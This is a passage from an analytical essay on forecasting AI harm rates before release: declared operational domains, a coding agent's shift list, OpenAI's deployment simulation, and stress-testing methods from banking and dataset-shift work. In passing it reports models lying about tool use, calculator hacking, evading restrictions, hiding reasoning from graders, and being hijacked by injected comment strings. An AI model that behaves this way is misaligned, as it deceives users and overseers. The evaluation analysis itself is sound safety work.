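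- evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after release
- adopt targeted measures against the risks from the first step

These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit resembles "preventable" in the driving rule, but has no model driver as a point of comparison.

Article 9 also requires tests before release, against metrics the provider has set in advance and preset thresholds that suit the intended purpose. The paragraphs on testing don't mention misuse, so it is unclear how much of the misuse evaluation must be done by running the system. According to Recital 65, the instructions should warn about foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, but providers don't have to give the system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse.

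### What the approach does well

Once a system's use is declared, evaluators can complete a list of situations to test. Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing* claims that the company's database of scenarios, after more than ten years of road testing, "converges to a representative set" for a given domain. This is the company's own assessment, and it covers only scenarios in which its car has to respond to someone else. Such a claim makes sense only for a fixed domain, not for driving in general.

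The declared domain also determines who is responsible for a crash. If a car crashes on a dry highway inside that domain, the developer has to explain why its tests missed the problem. Much of the responsibility moves to the owner if the owner bypasses the controls and sends the car into a blizzard.

The biggest practical advantage is that a developer can restrict the deployment when it can't extend the tests. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, lists functional restrictions among its safety measures. The software company could likewise limit its coding agent to the conditions of the 500 clean test runs, although the users and jobs would still differ from those in the tests. It would have more to test with each condition it relaxed.

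### Systems without a single purpose

This approach works poorly for general-purpose models. A provider that advertises a model for writing, coding, research and advice has declared a purpose that covers most office work, so the foreseeable uses are too many to list. Misuse is also hard to define. The provider can forbid specific uses, such as help with weapons, but a strange use that nobody thought to forbid isn't clearly outside a purpose as broad as "assist with any task".

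General-purpose models also have no equivalent of the 63 hours of ordinary traffic, because people invent new uses for a model after its release, whereas drivers were braking on highways long before cars were automated. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and they have their own Code of Practice.

Even when a model has no single purpose, whoever deploys it in a particular setting can declare the domain it will be used in. The model's supplier can't list everything its customers will do, but a software company that deploys it as an agent knows which employees have accounts, which tools the agent can use and which data it can read.

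Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define the domain as a certified subset of the world states an agent could encounter. As in driving, it covers physical conditions, what the system can perceive, and context such as the time of day. They add governance (who has authorised what) and social conditions, such as privacy and restricted roles.

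In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a care robot to check on people in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is badly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. Before the robot acts, the system decides whether the situation is inside the domain. If it is, the system sets a level of autonomy, the permitted tools and actions, and a maximum running time before the next check. If it isn't, the system restricts the plan or a person takes over. Acting outside the domain "invalidates all downstream guarantees", even if the robot is physically capable of the task.

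Bensalem and colleagues also argue that nobody can list, at design time, all the ways an agent might fail. This is consistent with their use of a domain, because a domain lists conditions, not failures. For example, a company can know that an agent will run overnight without knowing what will go wrong.

The proposal is an architecture on paper, and it only partly answers the objection. The company has to enforce the domain outside the model, because a model may not keep to written limits, as Lei and colleagues found with off-topic questions. Software can enforce permissions more easily than purposes. It can block the agent from the payroll database, but if some jobs need that database, it can't easily distinguish a legitimate query from snooping.

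Limiting guarantees to the certified domain also reflects the evidence accurately, but it doesn't protect anyone. If an agent deletes a customer's records, it doesn't help the customer to learn that the agent was outside its domain. Evaluators therefore need to test whether the controls at the domain's boundary work, and preferably what the agent does if they fail. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to keep the guarantees valid when conditions drift from those at certification.

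### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, people tend to think that someone should have seen it coming, because they know which details mattered and can trace in a few steps how the design led to the harm. Before release, the evaluators had to pick out that sequence of events from thousands of possible ones.

Whether an event was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly someone describes it. The draft of ISO 34505 notes that a scenario with exact values for everything has a probability of zero, so only a set of similar scenarios can have a frequency. Similarly, it was foreseeable before OpenAI's incidents that a long-running agent would try to get around a restriction, but the exact steps by which one model came to post its results in a public repository probably weren't. A critic will choose the broad description and the developer the detailed one, and both are accurate.

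Car regulators can partly avoid this argument because the traffic data and the threshold can exist before the crash. A team that evaluates an agent can get some of the same benefit by keeping a dated record of the shifts it considered, including the ones it decided not to test and why.

Such a record may also lead a company's lawyers to prefer a short list, because a written entry could prove that the company foresaw a problem. Omissions would be easier to spot if an outside reviewer drew up a separate list before release.

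### Eight shifts for the coding agent

Such a record might look like this for the company's coding agent, which does about 2,000 jobs a month. The scores and frequencies are illustrative.

- **Route to occurrence:** 0 if nobody knows of one, 1 if someone can describe one, 2 if it has happened at this company or nothing prevents it, 3 if it is planned or already happening.
- **Severity:** 1 if a reviewer sends the code back, 2 for a day of repairs, 3 for an outage or private data in the wrong hands, 4 for permanent loss of customer data or something as bad.
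- **Reason to expect changed behaviour:** 0 for none, 1 for weak or mixed evidence, 2 for a plausible cause, 3 for direct evidence from this agent or similar ones.

| Shift | Route | Jobs a month | Severity | Changed behaviour | Would restricting deployment remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team moves to a new programming language | 3 | 200 | 1 | 1 | Yes; keep the agent out of that code |
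| Employees write jobs in Portuguese | 3 | 150 | 1 | 1 | Yes, but the Lisbon office would have to write in English |
| Jobs run longer than eight hours | 3 | 100 | 3 | 3 | Yes; set a time limit |
| Users switch approval off | 3 | 800 | 3 | 1 | Yes; lock the setting |
| A second agent replaces the human reviewer | 2 | 400 | 2 | 2 | Yes; require a person |
| An employee asks for a colleague's salary | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes; block payroll data |
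| Someone accidentally grants access to the production database, the live one that customers depend on | 2 | 1 to 50 | 4 | 1 | Partly |
| A nonsense string in a code comment makes the agent ignore its restrictions | 0 | None known | 4 | 3 | Partly; block outside packages |

Multiplying the scores for route, severity and changed behaviour is a poor way to choose which shifts to test. Accidental production access would get 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, the same as the second agent and less than the salary question, which gets 12. Its total is low because it scores only 1 for changed behaviour, but the danger comes from the live data and doesn't depend on changed behaviour. The scores are also only rankings, so a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2.

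Going through the shifts one at a time makes more sense for the team. The nonsense string is a remote perturbation for now, so the team records it and revisits it if anyone finds a route. Deliberate attackers look for such routes, so a frequency of "none known" is less reassuring here than it would be for an accident.

The salary question is a good example of foreseeable misuse. The agent's ordinary jobs don't need payroll data, so the company can block access to it and test the block with a few requests. The company can also keep human reviewers until it has tested the second agent.

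The model will almost certainly encounter the new programming language and Portuguese, but the likely harm is small. Testing thirty jobs of each would be a sensible start. Even if all thirty runs are harmless, the harm rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is tolerable only if a reviewer will catch the mistakes, as the team expects.

The remaining shifts are long jobs and jobs run with approval switched off. The company could forbid both, but it wants the agent to work overnight, when nobody is awake to approve commands. The team should therefore test the two shifts together. Nearly all the overnight jobs will combine them, whereas if the shifts were independent, about 40 jobs a month would (40% of the 100 long jobs).

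### Where evaluators would disagree

Production access is the hardest of the eight shifts to judge. The company already forbids it, and the shift happens when that restriction fails, so restricting the deployment further doesn't remove the shift.

Suppose production credentials ended up in the wrong place three times last year, each time on a team that gives the agent five jobs a day. Suppose also that the careless clean-up command, which the evaluators scored as harmless, appeared in 5 of the 500 test jobs.

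One evaluator assumes that someone notices each mistake within a day. That makes 3 × 5 = 15 exposed jobs a year. If each job has a 1% chance of producing a destructive command, she can expect 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. She would fix the way the company handles credentials and spend the testing budget on overnight jobs.

Her colleague has read the incident reports and thinks the company found two of the three mistakes by luck. He assumes that a misplaced credential typically remains usable for 40 working days. That makes 3 × 5 × 40 = 600 exposed jobs and six destructive commands a year, so he would test this shift before any other.

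Both positions are reasonable, because three incidents are too few to show how long such mistakes usually last. The company's access logs might resolve the disagreement. The company could also make every production credential expire after a day, which would lower his estimate to hers if the expiry works.

In the meantime, the team can test the agent's behavior with little effort by leaving a fake production credential that connects to a dummy database in the sealed copy and seeing whether the agent uses it.

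## How well does past use show what a new model will meet?

A declared domain lists the situations that can come up, but not how often each one does. Developers can often measure the frequencies, because most new models replace an older one and serve the same users. A company with a popular chatbot has millions of recorded conversations, far more data than the 63 hours of driving used for the braking estimates.

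In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested deployment simulation at OpenAI. In this method, a developer replays recorded conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave after release. The forecast relies on the assumptions that next month's users will ask for much the same things as last month's and that the replay works like the live product.

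### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
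4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader for each one, which is a model with written instructions for labelling responses. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real responses, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked the old model for three hotels in Lisbon, got a list, and then asked which was cheapest. The new model gets that exchange and answers the last question. If it invents a price and claims to have looked it up, the grader that checks for lies about tool use should flag the response.

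The simulation stops after one response, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates. Still, the old model wrote the replies in the prefix, so the replay will mostly miss any tendency of the new model to make an early mistake that leads to worse ones, as some models did in OffTopicEval.

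### The test on GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers also made similar retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

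They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One predicts that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These exist for only nine of the 20 categories.

The simulation did well at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Across the three releases, a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases where challenging prompts were available. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

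The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% without those conditions. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses in the group of 13 were about extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong each time. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four, compared with two for the challenging prompts. The simulation is probably better at predicting these changes, but its lead comes from a handful of cases.

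### Does it beat assuming that nothing changes?

Predicting whether a problem will become more or less common is easier than predicting how common it will be. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know both.

Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

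These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation predicted little better than the previous model's rates did. The published rates give correlations of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

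The formal comparison came out the same way. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous rates. If a grader flags K of N real responses and the forecast was p, the forecast's score is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the data did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

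A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine that average. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
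| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is the kind of warning a developer needs. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. In the scoring, the gain from the first prediction nearly cancels the loss from the second, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss.

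Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed substantially. It was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change that much, only where the simulation's forecast differs from the previous rate. By the published figures, the two differed by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the simulation was closer in four of them. Eight categories is a small sample, but the result gives little reason to trust the simulation whenever it predicts a big change.

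The team also registered only its first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. It did so on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

| Forecasts | p-value against previous rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
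| Final, with errors in the comparison data corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that existed before release did not beat either method at the usual 5% threshold. The team made the final correction after seeing the results, so the paper doesn't treat the 0.047 as confirmation. The paper discloses all of this, including a copying error that made the simulation look better than it should have until the team fixed it.

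### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The best evidence for the audit step comes from the same behaviour, calculator hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knows of in this ChatGPT traffic. The team's audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found it. That is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and the team already knew about it.

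For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. The team concludes that any new kind occurs in fewer than roughly 1 in 35,000 responses. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample. The conclusion assumes that the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Where the errors came from

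A forecast can be wrong because users start to ask for different things or because the replay doesn't behave like the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes with three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A, its rate when it replays prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, which is the forecast
- B, its rate when it replays prefixes from its own users
- C, its real rate after release

The only difference between A and B is the prefixes, and the only difference between B and C is the environment. The total error is therefore the product of the two:

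A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

Suppose that A is 15, B is 10 and C is 20. The old prefixes multiply the forecast by 1.5 and the flawed environment halves it, so the forecast is only a quarter too low. A forecast can therefore be accurate just because two errors happen to cancel.

In the real data, the environment caused the largest errors. If the replay had matched the live product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was the software that generated the responses, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and reports that it has since fixed this.

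This is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do. But the comparison covers two successive models in the same product, and users wanted roughly the same things from both. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

Rates also change while the model stays the same. In the team's weekly figures, the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. For the categories that changed most, the difference between models was larger. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions rather than from changes in users.

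The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2 from 11 December to 31 January, while the real GPT-5.4 traffic came from 12 to 26 March. The team later concluded that more recent conversations would probably have been a better guide. The weekly variation also makes a single forecast rate hard to interpret, because a model can match it on average and still have some much worse weeks.

### Replaying an agent's work

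An agent's task is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files, servers and web pages that have changed since the original run. The developer can't safely give the unreleased model access to the live systems, because the model might then cause the kind of damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator makes up a plausible result. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

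- the original run, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any error or outage
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can actually run commands that need nothing from outside
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the start of a task with one real and one simulated continuation, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, where random guessing would give 50%.

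The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and the team tuned both over eight rounds. A different judge might still tell simulated runs from real ones. Convincing runs can also give the wrong harm rate, so it is more useful to check whether the replay reproduces known rates. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own past tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories, but the paper gives no real rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with that forecast.

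The original run helps less when the new model approaches the task very differently, but evaluators most want to see what happens when a new model does something its predecessor never did.

OpenAI has kept using the method. To test new safeguards, it replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. In September 2026, it reported a larger simulation in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison like this is more reliable than a forecast of either model's rate because a flaw in the simulator affects both models, though it may not affect them equally.

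### Can outsiders do it?

Few people outside an AI company can see its users' conversations. WildChat is a public substitute, with about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to release their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent records. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The loss in accuracy relative to the recent records is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were about two years old.

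The averages hide large differences in error between kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar comparison with five OpenAI models and picked out six categories that seemed closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have completed a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting, so the sample contains very little that resembles a long task.

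Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model is hiding doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents test conversations aimed at serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). They suggest that ordinary chats might reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or that both methods might mostly measure common faults such as made-up facts, but they don't know which explanation is right.

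The judge in that comparison was an OpenAI model, which might rate models from its own family too highly. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model. Without the other companies' records, nobody can check whether WildChat predicts how often their models misbehave in real use. OpenAI staff made and checked all the chat forecasts, using OpenAI's models and graders. Williams and colleagues ask other companies to test public data against their own records, which would be the most useful next step.

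### What old records leave out

The ChatGPT study excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, Codex, and use through the API, which lets other companies build on the models. The excluded users may well behave differently. For example, someone with an embarrassing or illegal request has an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat. The forecasts cover only the remaining traffic, so a company that builds its own agent on the model can't assume they apply to its product.

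The results also depend on the graders, which are the same for the forecast and the later measurement. A grader that misses half the harmful responses will probably do so both times, so the forecast would look accurate even though the real harm rate was twice as high. For the misalignment categories, the graders also read the model's reasoning, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the graders in the Codex simulation relied on that reasoning, this difference could account for some of the drop in flags.

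Past use is also a poor guide to the requests that a new affordance makes possible. People seldom ask a chatbot to book a flight if they know it can't, so the old records contain hardly any such requests. Once the new model gets a booking tool, people will start making them, and the model's mistakes can involve real money. Replaying more of the old conversations won't test for those mistakes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some unknown failures inevitably appear only once models are exposed to the full range of real use, and proposes searching users' reactions for signs of them. This method finds a failure only after it has affected someone.

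Rare failures are hard to find even if users and tools stay the same. Take a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of one million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a developer who samples one million would miss it about nine times out of ten. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if people have 100 million conversations with the product each month, the failure will happen about ten times a month. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

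Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could sample more heavily from conversations that look risky, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed to find rare failures, if developers have a fair idea of which conversations are risky. It still can't find a failure that depends on a tool the old model never had.

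## Can plausibility be measured as a distance from known conditions?

A developer who replays old conversations assumes that future use will be much like past use. A more cautious evaluator can assume that conditions will change by up to some fixed amount. The evaluator defines an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution within that distance of the known conditions, and finds the worst case in it. This avoids having to think of each shift separately, but it assumes that distance from known conditions is a good measure of plausibility.

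### How regulators test banks

In a stress test, a bank calculates how much it would lose in an imagined crisis, such as a recession in which house prices collapse. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) says that the scenarios need to be "sufficiently severe yet plausible". A bank learns little from a mild scenario, and its managers can dismiss the results of an implausible one.

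Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, argue that people who pick scenarios by hand may spend their time on implausible ones or overlook plausible ones that haven't happened yet. Breuer and colleagues instead define a region of plausible scenarios and have a computer search it for the largest loss.

A scenario in their method is a list of values, r, for risk factors such as economic growth, interest rates and exchange rates. Historical data supply the average of each factor, μ, and the covariance matrix, Cov, which records how much the factors vary and how they move together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scenario is from the average:

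Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)]

This is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and the average, adjusted for correlations. Suppose growth and unemployment have a correlation of −0.8, because unemployment usually rises when growth falls. If x and y are their distances from average in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation, the formula becomes:

Maha² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

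If growth is two standard deviations below average and unemployment is two above, the distance is 2.1. If both are two below, the distance is 6.3. Each factor moves equally far in both scenarios, but the second scenario is three times as far away because growth and unemployment usually move in opposite directions.

The computer then searches all scenarios with Maha(r) ≤ k for the one with the largest expected loss. A higher k allows more severe scenarios, which are also less plausible.

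A tester who stresses only growth must still choose a value for unemployment. If growth falls by two standard deviations and unemployment stays at its average, the distance is 3.3. If unemployment instead rises by 1.6 standard deviations, the amount expected from its correlation with growth, the distance is 2.0, the smallest possible for that fall in growth. Breuer and colleagues prove that using the expected value minimizes the distance for a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. The same logic supports testing the coding agent's overnight jobs with approval switched off, since the two usually go together.

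Earlier methods fixed the region's probability, for example by using the smallest ellipsoid that contains 95% of the distribution. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who do this for the same bond portfolio, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310. The second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high, because the ellipsoid must be larger to contain the same probability when there are more factors. For normally distributed factors, its radius is about 13.4 with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310. Fixing the Mahalanobis distance instead avoids this problem. An AI evaluator who fixed the probability could get a more severe worst case just by describing the same deployment in more detail.

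The search also shows which factors matter. Breuer and colleagues set one factor at a time to its worst-case value, leave the others at their averages, and compare the resulting loss with the loss when all factors are at their worst-case values. If the separate losses add up to less than the combined loss, the factors do extra harm together, which testing them one at a time will miss.

### From scenarios to distributions

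A harm rate depends on how often each situation comes up, so an AI evaluator needs to consider whole distributions as well as single scenarios. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, extended the search in this way. They measure distance with relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For known conditions P₀ and new conditions P, it is:

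I(P‖P₀) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/P₀(i)]

The sum covers every situation i. Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as P gives more weight to situations that were rare under P₀. It isn't symmetric, so the distance from P₀ to P usually differs from the distance from P to P₀.

If conditions have changed from P₀ to P, each new observation adds on average the relative entropy, I(P‖P₀), to the natural logarithm of the evidence for P over P₀. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3, so reaching them takes about 300 observations when the relative entropy is 0.01.

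The uncertainty set is a ball around P₀ that contains every distribution with a relative entropy of at most k from P₀. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives a formula for the worst distribution in this set. The formula multiplies the probability of each situation by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss in that situation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

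The formula is much simpler when a use can only be harmful or harmless. All harmful situations get the same factor, so the evaluator needs only two numbers, the known harm rate p and the new harm rate q. The smallest relative entropy that can produce the new rate is:

d(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The worst harm rate in the ball is the value of q above p at which d(q, p) equals the radius k. Suppose the known harm rate is 0.1% and the radius is 0.01. Trying q = 0.82% gives:

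0.0082 × ln(0.0082/0.001) + 0.9918 × ln(0.9918/0.999) ≈ 0.01725 − 0.00717 ≈ 0.0101

This is almost exactly the radius, so the worst harm rate is about 0.82%. The same calculation gives the worst rate for other radii.

| Radius | Worst harm rate | Harmful uses per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known conditions) | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 3.75% | 75 |
| 1 | 22% | 442 |
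| 6.91 or more | 100% | 2,000 |

The last row follows from a result that Breuer and Csiszár prove. Once the radius reaches −ln p, which is about 6.9 here, the ball includes a distribution in which every use is harmful.

An evaluator could report a worst case of 0.82% or 3.75% for the same system and test results by choosing a different radius. The theory doesn't determine which is right. Breuer and Csiszár write that the radius "has to be chosen by hand".

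The radius can matter more than the test result. A much safer system might do harm in one use in a million. Within a radius of 0.01, its worst harm rate is about 0.16%. The known rate is a thousand times lower than before, but the worst case is only about five times lower. If the known rate is exactly zero, however, the worst case is zero at every radius, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

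Using a clean test result as the known rate is therefore dangerous. If 500 runs produce no harm, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate under test conditions could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence). If it is 0.6%, the worst rate within a radius of 0.01 is about 2%.

### The inverse question

In reverse stress testing, the tester looks for the most plausible crisis that would use up a bank's capital, whereas an ordinary stress test estimates how much the bank could lose in a plausible crisis. Breuer and Csiszár show that the two problems are usually inverses with the same solution. One finds the smallest distance that produces a given loss, and the other finds the largest loss within a given distance.

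Suppose the company won't accept a harm rate above 1% for the system whose known rate is 0.1%. The smallest shift that could reach that limit has a relative entropy of d(0.01, 0.001) ≈ 0.014. The team can then consider whether a shift of that size is likely and which real changes might cause it. A harm limit is often easier to discuss than an abstract radius, since the company probably has an opinion about how much harm is too much.

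### Choosing what may shift

A ball allows conditions to change in any direction, including directions in which nothing in the real world is pushing them. In the first section's example, the coding agent's harm rate rose from 1% to 5% when long jobs grew from 5% to 25% of the total. The relative entropy of that change is:

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ 0.225

An evaluator who knows that only the share of long jobs will change, and by how much, can calculate the correct harm rate of 5%. An evaluator who knows only the size of the shift has to allow for the worst case within that radius, a harm rate of about 13%. The worst case assumes that harmful jobs become more common and every harmless job becomes rarer, as if someone were choosing jobs because they are harmful. That assumption may be reasonable when there is an attacker, but ordinary users don't choose jobs this way.

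Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, deal with this by letting the evaluator choose what may change. The evaluator divides the variables into three groups:

- those whose distribution stays fixed, such as patients' ages and diseases
- those that may shift given the fixed ones, such as which patients get a blood test
- the rest, which keep their usual relation to the others

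The evaluator also chooses a proportion of the data, such as 40%. The method then finds the subset of that size on which the model does worst, while keeping the distribution of the fixed variables unchanged. The proportion replaces the radius. At 40%, no situation can become more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common as before.

The choice of which variables may shift can change the worst case a lot. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs to a diagnostic model shift, the patients' ages in the worst case were very different from those in the original data. When they let only decisions to order tests shift, the ages stayed the same. A hospital about to change its testing policy needs the second result.

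They tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital (Hospital A), and they evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors ordered a particular test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. The worst 39% of cases at Hospital A had the same 23% ordering rate as Hospital B. The model's estimated accuracy on those cases roughly matched its real accuracy at Hospital B.

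This is encouraging because the researchers estimated the effect of a real shift without using Hospital B's patients. But they used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the 39%, so the experiment doesn't show that an evaluator could have picked the right size of shift beforehand. It also covers only one pair of hospitals, in the same health network. Accuracy is also a weak measure of safety here, because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

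In the worst cases the analysis found, the link between having sepsis and getting a test was weaker, which suggests that the model would do worse in hospitals that test nearly everyone. However, the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the worst-case group's share of the data, so analyzing the worst 10% of cases can require a very large dataset.

### Keeping the worst case realistic

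Even with the right variables, the worst case can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model predicts who is sick from the test results and from whether a doctor ordered a test. If testing can change without limit, the worst case for the model is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

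The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues gives the same worst case for any proportion below 27%. Because 27% of healthy patients get a test and 27% of sick patients don't, a smaller share of each group can consist entirely of healthy patients who got a test and sick patients who didn't. A proportion of 20% therefore corresponds to a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, though an evaluator who picks it may think of it as a fairly ordinary subgroup.

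Thams and colleagues instead shift causal mechanisms, the processes that determine one variable from others, such as how a doctor decides whether to order a test. They describe each change with a few numbers, δ, and limit how large those numbers can get. For a yes-or-no decision, δ changes the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no.

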